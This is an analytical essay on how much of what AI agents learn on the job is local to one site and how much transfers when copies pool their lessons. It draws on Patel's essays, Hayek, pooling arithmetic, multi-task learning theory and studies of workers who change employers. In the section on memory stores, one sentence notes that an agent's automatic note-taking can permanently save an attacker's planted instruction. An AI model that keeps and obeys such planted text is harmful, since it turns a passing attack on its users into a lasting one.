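# Local and transferable knowledge in what AI agents learn on the job

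## What an AI learns at work, and which of it could help elsewhere

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks in many steps, such as reading files, operating software, writing messages and checking the results. A company that sells an agent may run thousands of copies at once, each working for a different customer. If those copies retain anything from their work, some of it would help them in any job, such as a better order in which to do things, and some would apply only where the copy learned it, such as who signs off invoices over £500. How much there is of each matters because some writers on AI have forecast that a model could become far more capable simply by combining what all its copies learn at work.

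An *instance* is one running copy of a model, working for one user or organisation. A *site* is any place where an instance works and learns, such as a company, a codebase, a hospital or a home. A *lesson* is anything an agent retains from one task that changes how it does a later one, and its *scope* is the set of sites and situations in which it holds. *Local knowledge* means lessons that hold at one site but are useless or wrong at others. *Transferable knowledge* means lessons that improve work at sites other than the one where an instance learned them. *Pooling* means making the lessons of many instances available to all of them. *Negative transfer* occurs when a lesson from one site makes work at another site worse.

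### A month of bookkeeping

Suppose an agent spends a month keeping the accounts of a two-shop bakery in Leeds. The bakery and its bookkeeping program are imaginary, but the tax rules are real. Here are a dozen things the agent might learn.

| Scope | Lessons |
|---|---|
| This client only | "J. Marsh" and "Marsh Flour Ltd" on the bank statement are one supplier. The second shop's card takings reach the bank a day late. The phone bill on the company card is the owner's daughter's, so it is not a business cost. The owner answers texts before seven in the morning and ignores email. |
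| This bookkeeping program | Renewing the bank connection imports the last week's payments twice. After the month-end close, the program drops back-dated invoices without a warning. |
| This country's rules | A UK business generally cannot reclaim VAT, the sales tax, on entertaining customers. A cold loaf carries no VAT, while food sold hot to take away carries 20%. |
| Any bookkeeping | A discrepancy that divides by nine often means that someone swapped two digits. Reconciling the bank account first brings most other errors to light. |
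| Any long task | Open questions should go to the client in one message instead of a dozen. A note on why a figure changed saves working it out again later. |

Eight of the twelve would be useful elsewhere, but that count overstates the case for pooling. An agent that lacked the first four would get this bakery's books wrong every week, while one that didn't know the rule about nine would lose a few minutes. A good model also knows the VAT rules and the rule about nine before it starts, because textbooks and government guidance cover both. What it still has to learn on the job is probably more local than transferable, because nobody wrote the local details down where they could end up in training data.

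How widely a lesson applies also depends on how the agent words it. The fact that Marsh and Marsh Flour are the same firm is useful only to the bakery, but the same afternoon's work also produced "Check whether two similar supplier names are one firm before paying both", which would help with any client. An agent that generalises well gets more transferable knowledge from the same month of work, though it can also generalise too far. "Phone bills on company cards are private" would be a bad lesson for an agent working for a plumber. The lessons in the middle rows can also be applied too widely. For example, the rule about cold loaves is wrong in France, where bread does carry VAT. Some lessons also expire, such as the one about late card takings, which holds only until the bakery changes its card company.

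### Three places to keep a lesson

An agent can keep what it learns in the model's context window, in a memory store or in the model's weights. Where it keeps that knowledge affects what other instances can use.

A model's *context* is the text it can read during a session, including instructions, documents and the conversation. A lesson there takes effect at once, and anyone can paste the text into another instance's context. But it takes up space and, by default, is lost when the session ends. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), a podcaster who often interviews AI researchers, describes writing an essay with a model whose suggestions were poor for four paragraphs but became good once it had seen his corrections. By the next session, the model had lost what it had learned. Summarising the session helps only in part. Patel found that a coding agent would undo an improvement they had worked out together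 because the summary left out the reason for it.

A *memory store* is a set of written notes outside the model, which the agent searches and reads while it works. What agents learn is easiest to pool when it is stored this way. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) points out that people can inspect such notes, edit them and move them between agents. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that stores kept their value when a different model took them over. If a million bakeries pooled their notes, though, each bakery's agent would still have to find the few that apply to its own. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) stresses that notes add to what an agent can look up without making the underlying model more skilled. It also warns that automatic note-taking can make a passing attack permanent if the agent saves an attacker's planted instruction in its memory.

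A model's *weights* are the numbers that training sets, and changing them changes the model itself. Instances of a model normally share one set, so a lesson written there reaches every copy and nobody has to look it up. This is useful for the rule about nine but a problem for the daughter's phone bill. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that one set of weights serves millions of people, with no way to tell them apart at the level of the weights. Developers can get round this with an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that only one customer's instances load on top of the shared model. They can copy an adapter whole to other instances of the same model, but they can't easily extract a single lesson from it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) cites the difficulty of locating a fact in the weights, such as a user's birthday, as one reason most deployed agents rely on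 notes.

Two studies from November 2026 only partly support the idea that local facts always belong in text and general skill in weights. In one of them, *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) ran a small open model through 109 tasks in four environments, including one code repository and one database. They scored each task before the agent could learn from it, so the scores reflect what it had learned from earlier tasks in the same environment. The agent succeeded 28.8% of the time when it retained nothing, 49.4% with records of its past attempts in context, and 51.6% when reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) also updated its weights. The records saved the agent from looking things up again, but they also led it to skip checks that the new task needed, and the weight training helped to restore those checks.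 The text therefore seems to have supplied most of the facts, and the weight training a habit of checking. That habit looks more transferable than the facts, but a test inside one environment at a time cannot settle that.

In *Route to Remember*, Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026) stored purely personal facts in model weights. They trained a separate adapter for each of eight users in a benchmark of long conversations, teaching the model to answer without notes as it would have answered with them. It got 59.9% of questions right, against 47.8% for a system that searched a text store. The training method mattered a great deal, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reached only 36.9%. The adapters gradually lost older facts, and they did worse than the text store when the right answer was that a user had never mentioned something. Checking the adapter's answers against the text store added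 another 6.2 points. A lesson kept in weights may therefore be as local as any note, so updating a model's weights from deployment does not by itself mean that anyone else's instance improved.

### Patel's case for pooling, and his case for local skill

In his June 2025 post, Patel argued that human workers are useful less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements with practice. Models of the time could not do this from one session to the next, and he expected the gap to hold back their use in offices for years. He gave even odds that an AI would learn on the job as well as a human by 2032. He argued that once models could do this, their copies could also combine what they learned, which no human can do. One AI would in effect be "learning how to do every single job in the world", and it might become a superintelligence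 quite quickly with no further progress in algorithms. He called this a broadly deployed intelligence explosion, as opposed to one inside a laboratory.

*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* relays a suggestion from the researcher Beren Millidge that specialised agents go out to work and bring their lessons back to a central model, which absorbs them in batches. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026, Patel describes one way to do this, called on-policy self-distillation. After a long session, the base model is trained to match the predictions it makes with the whole session in its context. In Patel's scenario, by the end of 2027 an agent might work beside someone for a week and get a thumbs up, after which the base model would absorb what the agent had learned. Every user's AI would then improve from every other user's sessions.

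In the same essays, Patel also argues, just as hard, that much of what a job requires is local. In the December post he considers the objection that it is cheaper to teach a model a skill once, in training, than again for each company. He accepts this for common tools such as web browsers, but thinks people underrate "how much company and context specific skills are required to do most jobs". His example comes from a dinner with a biologist, whose work includes looking at slides and deciding whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher at the dinner called this a textbook problem that would be easy to train for. Patel replies that nobody would gain by building a training pipeline for the way one particular lab prepares its slides, and then another for that lab's next small task. By June 2026 he was saying that such information cannot go into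 a shared training run at all. He notes that the online learning that companies have shipped so far, as in the code editor Cursor, teaches a model the same thing from all its users.

These two claims are in tension. If most of what agents learn at work resembles that lab's practices with slides, merging a million instances yields a model that knows the habits of a million labs, which hardly helps an instance starting at a new one. If most of it transfers, merging is powerful, but jobs need less company-specific skill than Patel says, and a developer could supply much of the rest through ordinary training. Both claims can hold only if work requires a lot of local knowledge and also teaches enough transferable knowledge to be worth collecting.

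Even if only a small share of what each instance learns is transferable, those lessons could add up when pooled across a million instances, although Patel expects diminishing returns as the number grows. Experience at many sites might also teach a model how to settle into a new one, including which questions to ask in the first week and whose answers to trust. Knowing how to acquire local knowledge would itself be transferable, and it may be the best hope for reconciling the two halves of Patel's view. He does not estimate how large either effect is.

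His most recent statement, *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, comes closest to separating local from transferable knowledge. In it, Patel says that updating one user's weights is different from pooling all the separately updated versions back into the main model. He adds that the second may be technically harder but that "in due time that too will be solved". He treats this as an engineering problem. Better methods might well extract more of the general lesson behind a local one, but knowledge about Marsh Flour still won't help a bakery that buys from someone else. Two of his predictions also depend on different kinds of knowledge. He expects the leading developer's advantage to compound as its model learns from more users, which requires lessons that transfer. He also expects customers to find it hard to switch, because a new model would be like a new employee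 who knows nothing about the organisation. This second prediction depends on local knowledge.

### Replies to Patel

Some critics doubt that learning on the job is the bottleneck. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thinks that people could solve much of what Patel complains about by putting more effort into existing tools. Someone who wants a model to know their style can put a set of worked examples in its context. A coding agent that keeps undoing an improvement can leave a comment in the code explaining it, as a human programmer would. These remedies are local, since the examples belong to one writer and the comment stays in one codebase. If they suffice, companies can give agents the local knowledge they need without any new method of learning, and none of that knowledge is pooled. Mowshowitz also suspects that most hours of white-collar work are not bespoke, and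 that Patel generalises from an unusually demanding job. That would leave less local knowledge to acquire. Both this view and Patel's claim that people underrate such knowledge are guesses without figures to support them.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a different objection in a comment under Patel's June 2025 post. He wrote that for most useful tasks, something other than learning on the job holds AIs back. In software engineering, they could not match a human given three hours, usually because they were bad agents or were confused. This objection described the models of mid-2025 and becomes weaker as models manage longer work, because more of the remaining gap is then likely to be knowledge of the particular workplace. Another of Greenblatt's points is less dated. If learning efficiently from little data turns out to need a great deal of computing, copies that learn on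 the job might not become a superintelligence quickly, even if their lessons transfer perfectly. Nathan Lambert, in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, goes further than either critic and argues that the ability Patel describes does not matter for the path AI is on.

A short post by the blogger nathom, *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, bears more directly on pooling. A developer could collect records of its coding agent's successful work and retrain the model on them every month. Nathom grants that this might produce a very strong coding agent. In his or her view, it would improve the "world model", the model's general picture of how things work, but leave out the "world state", which is what is happening in this job now. The first corresponds roughly to transferable knowledge and the second to local knowledge, though plenty of local knowledge is stable. The bakery owner's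 dislike of email, for example, may last for decades. If nathom is right, monthly retraining is a good way to pool transferable knowledge, but each instance would know no more about the bakery than before.

### Hayek on the man on the spot

Hayek (1945) made the case for the local side of this dispute much earlier, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. His argument against central economic planning rests on a division of knowledge into two kinds. Scientific knowledge consists of general rules, and he granted that a body of well-chosen experts might hold the best of it. The other kind is "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", in which almost everyone has some advantage over everyone else. His examples are a shipper who fills the half-empty voyages of tramp steamers and an estate agent who knows of passing opportunities. He also points out that people still have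 much to learn in any occupation after their training, and that they spend much of their working lives "learning particular jobs", which is very nearly Patel's second claim.

Hayek then explains why the centre cannot simply collect this knowledge. Somebody would have to turn it into statistics, which lump together things that differ in place and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. Nobody can tell from an average over a thousand bakeries when the second shop's takings arrive. A statistical compromise called *partial pooling* estimates a quantity for one site by a weighted mix of that site's own data and everyone's. This weakens the objection for quantities that vary moderately from site to site, but it doesn't help with facts that have no counterpart elsewhere. Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with the "man on the spot", but he thought that person also needed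 some information from elsewhere. Someone who uses tin, for example, can learn from a higher price that it has become scarcer, and doesn't need to know why. In Hayek's economy, people share a great deal of information in very condensed form, while the details stay local.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, applies the argument to AI. Reed thinks that in most lines of work, the data a model would need to become good does not exist until someone deals with real customers, so no amount of simulation in a data centre can replace putting AI to work. This supports Patel's view of where lessons come from, but it doesn't settle whether what an agent learns from one set of customers holds for the next.

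Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, dispute Hayek's premise, arguing that AI turns knowledge that used to sit in people's heads into something a company can record, copy and send. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which stock was surplus and which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters can now learn such things from its till data. In their model, once local knowledge can be transferred, central control becomes more efficient if the gains from coordination are large enough. They expect the exceptions, which include rare situations with little data and highly idiosyncratic tastes, to shrink.

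If they are right, much of Hayek's obstacle to *collecting* local knowledge disappears. But a headquarters collects facts about a shop to run that shop, so they need not be true of any other. Pooling lessons between sites is useful only if the lessons apply at more than one site. An agent could easily tell every other instance in the world about the bakery's late card takings, but the instance keeping a florist's books would have no use for the information.

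## How to calculate what pooling adds

A few lines of arithmetic can give a rough estimate of the gain from pooling, but the model depends on what the agents are learning. Some knowledge is a quantity that varies from site to site, such as how late a firm's customers pay. Some is a skill with a common core and local details, such as reading a bank statement. Agents also learn from situations they either have or haven't met before, such as an odd tax case. Each kind needs its own model, and in every model further pooling stops adding anything at a point that depends on how much of the knowledge is local.

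### Quantities that vary from site to site

Suppose the bakery also supplies some cafés, and its agent wants to forecast how many days late they will pay. It could average the invoices it has seen, but an average of three invoices is mostly luck. It could use the average for all the businesses whose books other instances keep, but this bakery's customers may be slower than most. Partial pooling mixes the two averages. If both kinds of variation are roughly bell-shaped, the best weight to put on the bakery's own average is

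weight = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ² is the variance of the true averages across sites, σ² is the variance of a single observation around its site's average, and n is the number of observations at the site. The remaining weight goes on everyone's average, which this formula treats as known exactly.

Suppose sites typically differ by one day (τ² = 1) and single invoices by three days (σ² = 9). If the average across all sites is 10 days late and the bakery's own is 12, the agent should forecast 10.5 days after three invoices, 11 after nine and 11.5 after 27. The weight on the bakery's own average also gives the size of the gain, because partial pooling multiplies that average's expected squared error by the weight.

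| Invoices seen | Weight on own data | Squared error, own data only | Squared error, everyone's average only | Squared error, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 27 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.25 |

Pooling cuts the error by three quarters for an agent with three invoices, but by only one quarter for an agent with 27. If sites do not differ at all, τ² is zero, so the weight is zero too and the agent can ignore which site it is at. If sites differ greatly, the weight is close to one and other sites' data are nearly useless. The weight also approaches one as n grows, provided the sites differ at all. Whether an agent should treat a quantity as local therefore depends partly on how long the agent has been at the site.

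Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021) prove a similar result for a much broader class of problems in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*. Federated learning means training on data that stay on many separate devices or with many separate organisations. In their setting, ignoring constant factors, either sharing one model across all sites or training each site alone is always as good as any method can guarantee. The shared model is the better choice until the differences between sites exceed a certain level, which is about one over the number of observations per site when sites are of equal size. The matching point in the table is nine invoices, where the two extremes do equally well. Partial pooling halves the error there, which is the most it can ever improve on the better extreme. A developer who doesn't want to work out weights can therefore train both ways, test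 both and keep the better one, as Chen and colleagues suggest.

A few sites are enough to get most of the gain from partial pooling. An agent that estimates the overall average from m equal sites, including its own, gets a fraction 1 − 1/m of the gain it would get if it knew that average exactly. A hundred sites provide 99% of that gain, so going from a hundred to a million adds less than one percentage point.

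In the best-known demonstration of pooling, described by Albert (2024) in *Contributions of Carl Morris in sports analytics, a memorium*, Bradley Efron and Carl Morris took 18 baseball players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season and predicted their batting averages for the rest of it. They deliberately included an extreme case, Roberto Clemente, who had hit safely 18 times out of 45, an average of 0.400. They estimated how much the players truly differed by comparing the spread of the 18 averages with the spread that luck alone would produce. Most of the spread looked like luck, and their formula moved every player's average 80% of the way towards the group average. The total squared error of these predictions was 0.022, against 0.077 when each player's own early average was used as the prediction. Albert points out that the formula would have moved the averages less if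 the players' abilities had differed more.

These improvements are averages over all the sites, and pooling can make estimates worse for an unusual site. With three invoices, an agent would do better using only its own data if its customers' true average payment time differs from the norm by more than about 2.2 days. If sites vary in a bell curve, about one in forty is this unusual. This is a mild form of negative transfer, and it fades as the site accumulates its own invoices.

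### Skills with a shared core

An agent that sorts bank payments learns something more complicated than an average. Theorists of *multi-task learning*, the study of learning several related tasks together, usually split such a skill into two parts. A shared *representation* turns the raw input into a few useful features, such as whether a payment is regular and whether the payee sells things the business uses. A small rule at each site then turns those features into an answer. All the sites can help learn the representation, but each has to learn its own rule.

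*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter 2011, first appeared in 2000) calculates how many examples each site must supply to reach a given accuracy. With m sites, the number scales roughly as a + b/m, where a reflects the examples needed to learn the site's rule once the right features are known, and b reflects the examples needed to learn the features. In Baxter's main example, a small neural network computes the features, a depends on the number of features, and b depends on the number of adjustable weights in the network. The bounds leave out constant factors, so the numbers below are only illustrative.

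| Sites | Examples per site if a = 2,000 and b = 8,000 | Examples per site if a = 8,000 and b = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 2,800 | 8,200 |
| 100 | 2,080 | 8,020 |
| 10,000 | 2,001 | 8,000 |

Pooling can cut the data an agent needs to a fifth if four-fifths of its skill is shared, but it saves at most a fifth if four-fifths is local. Baxter notes that if nothing is shared, learning many tasks is as hard per task as learning one, and if nothing is local, the data needed per task keeps falling in inverse proportion to the number of tasks.

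Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, bound the error instead of the number of examples. Leaving out a small term for unlucky samples, their first theorem has the form

error ≤ A/√(nm) + B/√n

where the error is the excess over the best that the method could achieve, averaged over the sites. A reflects how complicated the shared representation is, and B how complicated the site rules are. The first part shrinks with the total experience of all the sites, the second only with the experience at each one.

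That theorem covers the sites that supplied the data. For an instance starting at a new site, Maurer and colleagues' second theorem replaces the shared part with one that shrinks as 1/√m, where m is the number of old sites, no matter how many examples each one provided. They explain this with an extreme case in which every example from a given task is identical, so more examples from the same task would be worthless and only more tasks would help. A hundred bakeries count as a hundred sites even if each provides ten years of records. Experiments with household robots have tested a similar relation, measuring performance against the number of homes.

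Pooling helps most when the raw data have many more dimensions than useful features. If the data have d dimensions and only K shared features matter, pooling across unlimited sites multiplies the error bound by √(K/d). With 1,000 dimensions and 10 features, the bound falls to a tenth of its original value. If d is close to K, pooling isn't worth the extra computing. In the paper's simple classification problem, having well over K²d sites is sufficient, though fewer may do. Here that means well over 100,000 sites, whereas a hundred were plenty for averaging invoices.

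Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, obtain a better result for new sites, in which extra examples at the old sites do help. They assume that all sites draw their inputs from the same distribution and that the old sites are diverse enough. With n examples at each of m old sites and n₀ at the new one, their bound is roughly

error ≤ (1/ν) × √((H + mF)/(nm)) + √(F/n₀)

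H measures the complexity of the shared representation, F measures the complexity of a site's rule, and ν measures the diversity of the old sites. Halving ν doubles the first term. If the old sites are too much alike, the agents learn only a small part of the representation, and a new site may depend on the rest. A thousand bakeries with nearly identical books would teach an agent little about a law firm that holds its clients' money. More bakeries would not help, because the firm needs features that no bakery uses. Adding sites also can't remove the F/n inside the first square root, which comes from limited data at each old site.

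All of these are upper bounds on the error, so an actual agent may do much better. Their form is more useful than their size because it separates the error that more sites can reduce from the error they can't.

### Rare situations

Much of what experienced workers know is what to do in cases that seldom come up. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, studies the simplest possible learner of this kind. It memorises the right answer for every situation it meets and fails only when a situation is new. If situation i has probability p_i, its expected failure rate after N cases is the sum over all situations of

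p_i × (1 − p_i)^N

which is the chance that a situation has not come up so far but comes up next. Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, use the statisticians' name for this quantity, the missing mass, and mention that Alan Turing developed a way of estimating such things while breaking the Enigma cipher. Turing's estimate is the share of cases so far that were the only one of their kind. A developer could calculate that from its agents' logs, provided it could tell when two cases were the same.

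Suppose the probability of situation i is proportional to 1/i², so the tenth most common situation is a hundred times rarer than the most common. After N cases, an agent will have met most situations with a probability above 1/N, which are roughly the √N most common. The remaining situations have a total probability of about 1/√N. With the constants included, about 7% of cases are still new to the agent after 100 cases, and 0.7% after 10,000. Because this share shrinks as 1/√N, the agent needs four times the experience to halve its failures.

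Pooling multiplies experience. If 10,000 sites share the same mix of situations and contribute equally, each instance has the benefit of 10,000 times as many cases, and failures from unfamiliar situations fall by a factor of √10,000, or 100. But this applies only to lessons that hold at every site. Let λ be the fraction of a lone agent's failures that come from missing local knowledge, and assume that pooling does nothing for those. With m sites, the failures that remain, as a fraction of the original number, are

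λ + (1 − λ)/√m

For 10,000 sites, this is λ + (1 − λ)/100. At λ = 0.2 it is 0.208, so pooling reduces failures by a factor of about 4.8. At λ = 0.8 it is 0.802, and the factor is only 1.25.

| Sites pooled | Times fewer failures, λ = 0 | Times fewer failures, λ = 0.2 | Times fewer failures, λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 4.4 | 1.24 |
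| 10,000 | 100 | 4.8 | 1.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 1.25 |

The improvement from pooling cannot exceed 1/λ, however many sites take part. A developer with a hundred sites and λ at 0.8 already has nearly all the improvement pooling can give, and would gain more from reducing local failures than from adding sites. The ceiling assumes that pooling does not reduce local failures, which may be too pessimistic. If pooling also helped agents learn their way around a new site faster, and this halved their local failures, the improvement at 10,000 sites would rise from 1.25 to about 2.5.

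### The thousandth consultant

In his December 2025 essay, Patel expected diminishing returns from learning on the job. He thought the first 1,000 consultant agents would each learn a great deal, and the next 1,000 less. He doubted that the millionth agent would see something very important that the other 999,999 had missed. He said he wouldn't be surprised by a power law in the number of agents, meaning that each doubling cuts the remaining failures by the same proportion.

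The coverage model supports most of this. If each agent handles 1,000 cases and probabilities again follow 1/i², the first agent meets about 43 different situations. The thousandth agent meets on average 0.7 situations that no earlier agent has met. The millionth meets on average 0.02, so it has roughly a one in fifty chance of seeing anything new. The first 1,000 agents together remove 97% of the failures that pooling can remove, and the next 1,000 remove another 0.9%.

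Together, those later agents, from the thousandth to the millionth, would still find some 42,000 further situations, which account for about one case in 1,500 in total. That hardly matters in routine consulting, but it might be the main reason to pool in work where a single unfamiliar case can ruin a client or kill a patient. The model doesn't capture this because it gives every failure the same weight.

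How fast the returns diminish depends heavily on the tail. Hutter shows that if probabilities fall as 1/i^(1+α), the failure rate falls as N to the power −α/(1+α). The 1/i² case has α = 1. With a much longer tail, at α = 0.1, pooling 10,000 sites cuts the transferable failures by a factor of only 2.3, and even a million sites would leave more than a quarter of them. If probabilities fall exponentially instead, the failure rate falls as 1/N, and 10,000 sites cut these failures 10,000-fold. So the long tail that would make the millionth instance worth having also means that pooling reduces failures slowly. Patel's power law holds in all these cases, but if there are only finitely many situations, the failures eventually fall exponentially instead.

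It holds only for the transferable part, however. Total failures follow a power law at first and then flatten out at λ. This matters for Patel's prediction that the leading developer's advantage will compound. A developer with 10,000 sites would have about 8% fewer failures than a rival with 1,000 if λ = 0.2, and about 0.5% fewer if λ = 0.8. For such a lead to compound, a slightly better agent would have to attract customers fast enough to make up for the diminishing returns.

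Hutter's learner only memorises, and a language model can do better by working out rules that cover many situations. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) restates Hutter's result and contrasts it with what happens on data built from nested rules, where the error stays high until the learner has enough examples to infer the rules, then drops steeply. If agents' work has this structure, pooling could give them enough examples to infer rules that none would work out alone, and the first few hundred sites might add less than the next few hundred.

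### What the models leave out

In all three models, what an agent learns stays true, but many real local facts change. If an agent needs a fact once a month and the fact changes about every ten months, the agent will get it wrong roughly one time in ten, however long it has worked there. In the invoice example, if only the last nine invoices still describe how the cafés behave, n never exceeds nine and the weight on the bakery's own data never exceeds a half. Change therefore causes some local failures to continue, but it can also keep the pooled average useful for longer. Without change, an agent's local failures should decline as it gains experience, so λ is not constant. Researchers have measured how much pooled lessons help personal assistants that already have local experience.

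The models also assume that the agent starts with no knowledge, while a real agent has already learned from textbooks in training. Suppose that training was equivalent to the pooled experience of 10,000 sites. Pooling 10,000 real sites then only doubles the agent's experience, and its transferable failures fall by a factor of √2 instead of 100. At λ = 0.2, total failures would fall by a factor of 1.3 instead of 4.8. This is probably the most important correction for a capable AI model. It overcorrects where the lessons are general but nobody has written them down, because training then contributes little and the original calculation is more accurate.

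Finally, the coverage model assumes that agents know which lessons are general. If they apply local lessons in the wrong place, the resulting failures reduce the gain from pooling. When λ is 0.8, pooling removes at most a fifth of all failures, so the benefit disappears if misapplied lessons add that many. When λ is 0.2, pooling can remove up to four fifths, so it would take four times as many added failures to cancel the maximum benefit.

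More data won't necessarily help agents identify which sites to learn from. In *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) examine a seemingly easy case in which the same rule is best at every site, but some sites' data reveal much more than others' about how to do well at the target. Someone who knew how useful each site was could keep improving by adding sites. But if the right answers are noisy enough, no method that uses only the data can guarantee any improvement from adding sites while the amount of data at each stays fixed. Ranking the sites by how close they are to the target is enough to recover nearly all of the gain, and the best choice may leave some sites out. A company that sells bookkeeping agents could roughly rank its customers using what it already knows about them, such as their country, trade and software. For the bakery, other British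 bakeries on the same program would come first.

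## People who change employers

Economists have studied the split between local and transferable knowledge since the 1960s by following people who change jobs and testing whether what they learned at one employer still helps at the next. Researchers have run versions of this test on heart surgeons, stock analysts and more than 100,000 German workers. Their estimates of how much an experienced worker loses by moving differ, partly because people vary in ways that copies of a model do not.

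### Who pays for training

Gary Becker's *Human Capital* (1964) distinguishes *general human capital*, which makes a worker more productive at many firms, from *firm-specific human capital*, which does so only at the present employer. Double-entry bookkeeping is general, while knowing which director will approve a late invoice is firm-specific. General human capital is close to transferable knowledge, and firm-specific human capital is close to local knowledge, with the firm as the site.

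Becker used the distinction to explain who pays for training. Suppose a firm spends £5,000 teaching a bookkeeper something that makes her worth £2,000 a year more to any employer. Rivals will offer her up to £2,000 more, and the firm must match them or lose her, so it never gets its money back. In a competitive labour market the worker therefore pays for general training, usually by accepting a low wage while she learns, as apprentices do. If the training is useful only at this firm, no rival will pay her more for it, and the firm can keep some of the gain. The firm and the worker tend to share both the cost and the return of such training, because she would have no reason to stay if the firm kept the whole gain, and if she had paid the whole cost she would lose that money when the firm let her go.

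An experienced worker with firm-specific skill therefore earns more than she could elsewhere, so her pay should fall if she has to leave. Economists have long used such falls as a rough measure of local knowledge. In many studies, a year with the same firm raised pay by nearly as much as a year of general work experience. Lazear (2003), in *Firm-Specific Human Capital*, found this hard to believe. The usual examples of firm-specific skill are knowing where the restrooms are, whom to ask and how to use an odd piece of equipment. He thought such things must matter far less in almost every job than what people learn about the work itself.

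### The same skills in different mixtures

Lazear's alternative is that every skill is general, but each firm needs its own mixture. He knew of a small Silicon Valley start-up that sold tax software, whose managers needed some tax law, some economics and some Java programming. Plenty of firms use each of these, but hardly any others want all three in the same amounts. With two skills, A and B, a worker's potential earnings at firm i are

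yᵢ = wᵢA + (1 − wᵢ)B

where wᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the firm puts on skill A. Take a manager with 8 units of tax knowledge (A) and 2 of programming (B). At a firm with a weight of 0.8 on tax, she earns 6.8. At a firm with a weight of 0.3, she earns 3.8. Her loss of 3 is the difference between the firms' weights (0.5) times the difference between her skills (6). A colleague with 5 units of each would earn 5 at both firms and lose nothing by moving, but would earn less than she does at the tax-heavy firm.

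In Lazear's model, workers choose what to learn, and those who expect to stay choose a more lopsided mix of skills. He simulated workers with a 90% chance of staying, at firms that each used only one of two skills. The part of their pay that depended on staying was nine-tenths as large as the part they could take anywhere. It was a tenth as large when the chance of staying was 30% and the weights firms put on the skills were spread evenly. Workers can therefore lose a lot of pay by leaving even if everything they have learned is useful elsewhere.

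Lazear's theory also predicts that people lose less when they have many employers to choose from. If the manager had a second offer from a firm with a weight of 0.7, she would take it and lose only 0.6. Becker's theory gives no obvious reason why more employers would reduce the loss, since knowing who does what at one firm does not become more useful when more firms open nearby. Lazear's theory can explain, too, why firms sometimes pay for training that looks general. If no other employer wants the whole mixture of skills, workers won't pay the full cost of acquiring it.

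Pooling would help far more if Lazear is right. The manager lost money only because she had little programming skill, and a person has limited time to learn. A model that pooled lessons from tax firms and software firms might have 8 units of each skill and would then score 8 at either firm. When an agent arrives at a new site, some of its failures that look local may occur because it lacks general skills that its old site never required. In the failure model used earlier, this would make the local share look larger than it is, and so make the potential benefit of pooling look smaller.

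Lazear treated knowledge that is useful at only one firm as a special case, in which the firm values something that no other firm does, such as knowing the personalities of its staff. Measurement is needed to tell whether this case is as minor as he thought.

### Performance in a new place

A study of people who change jobs has to separate the effect of the move from the effect of getting older and more experienced. Huckman and Pisano (2003), in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, avoided this problem by studying heart surgeons, some of whom work at several hospitals in the same week. They used records of more than 38,000 coronary bypass operations in Pennsylvania in 1994 and 1995, involving 203 surgeons and 43 hospitals. In an average quarter, about 30% of the surgeons worked at more than one hospital. The surgeons were mostly independent contractors, while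 the nurses, technicians and anaesthetists usually belonged to one hospital.

The researchers asked whether patients were less likely to die if their surgeon had operated more often in the previous quarter, and whether it mattered where those operations took place. They adjusted for how ill each patient was and for the recent death rates of the surgeon and the hospital. About 18 more operations at the same hospital were associated with a risk of death roughly 0.3 percentage points below the typical 1.8%. Ten more operations at other hospitals made no measurable difference. They estimated that having every surgeon work only at their main hospital would have prevented about 12 of the state's roughly 600 deaths a year after this operation.

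Surgeons may benefit from practice at the same hospital because they become familiar with it, or because they gain influence there, since a surgeon who brings in a lot of business may get the best nurses. When Huckman and Pisano added the surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations as a measure of influence, the benefit of practice at the same hospital shrank by about a fifth but remained clear. However, the difference between that benefit and the benefit of practice elsewhere became statistically weak. The estimate for practice elsewhere was also imprecise, so the study doesn't show that such practice is worthless.

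The study measured what a little more practice added to surgeons' skill. These surgeons already had up to seven years of specialist training after medical school, and all of them could perform a bypass at any hospital in the state. Like a model that has read the textbooks, they may have had mostly local things left to learn, so the study doesn't show that most of a surgeon's skill is local.

A later study, *Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience*, followed 71 heart and chest surgeons for ten years after the introduction of a new procedure. Practice at the procedure itself improved their performance more than practice at related ones, but the benefit was also more specific to the hospital where they had practised. This may be partly because surgeons and their colleagues learn about each other. Chen (2020), in *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance*, used US Medicare records for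 two heart procedures to measure how much the doctor performing the procedure had previously worked with the doctors caring for the patient in hospital. A one-standard-deviation increase in this shared experience cut deaths within 30 days by 10–13%.

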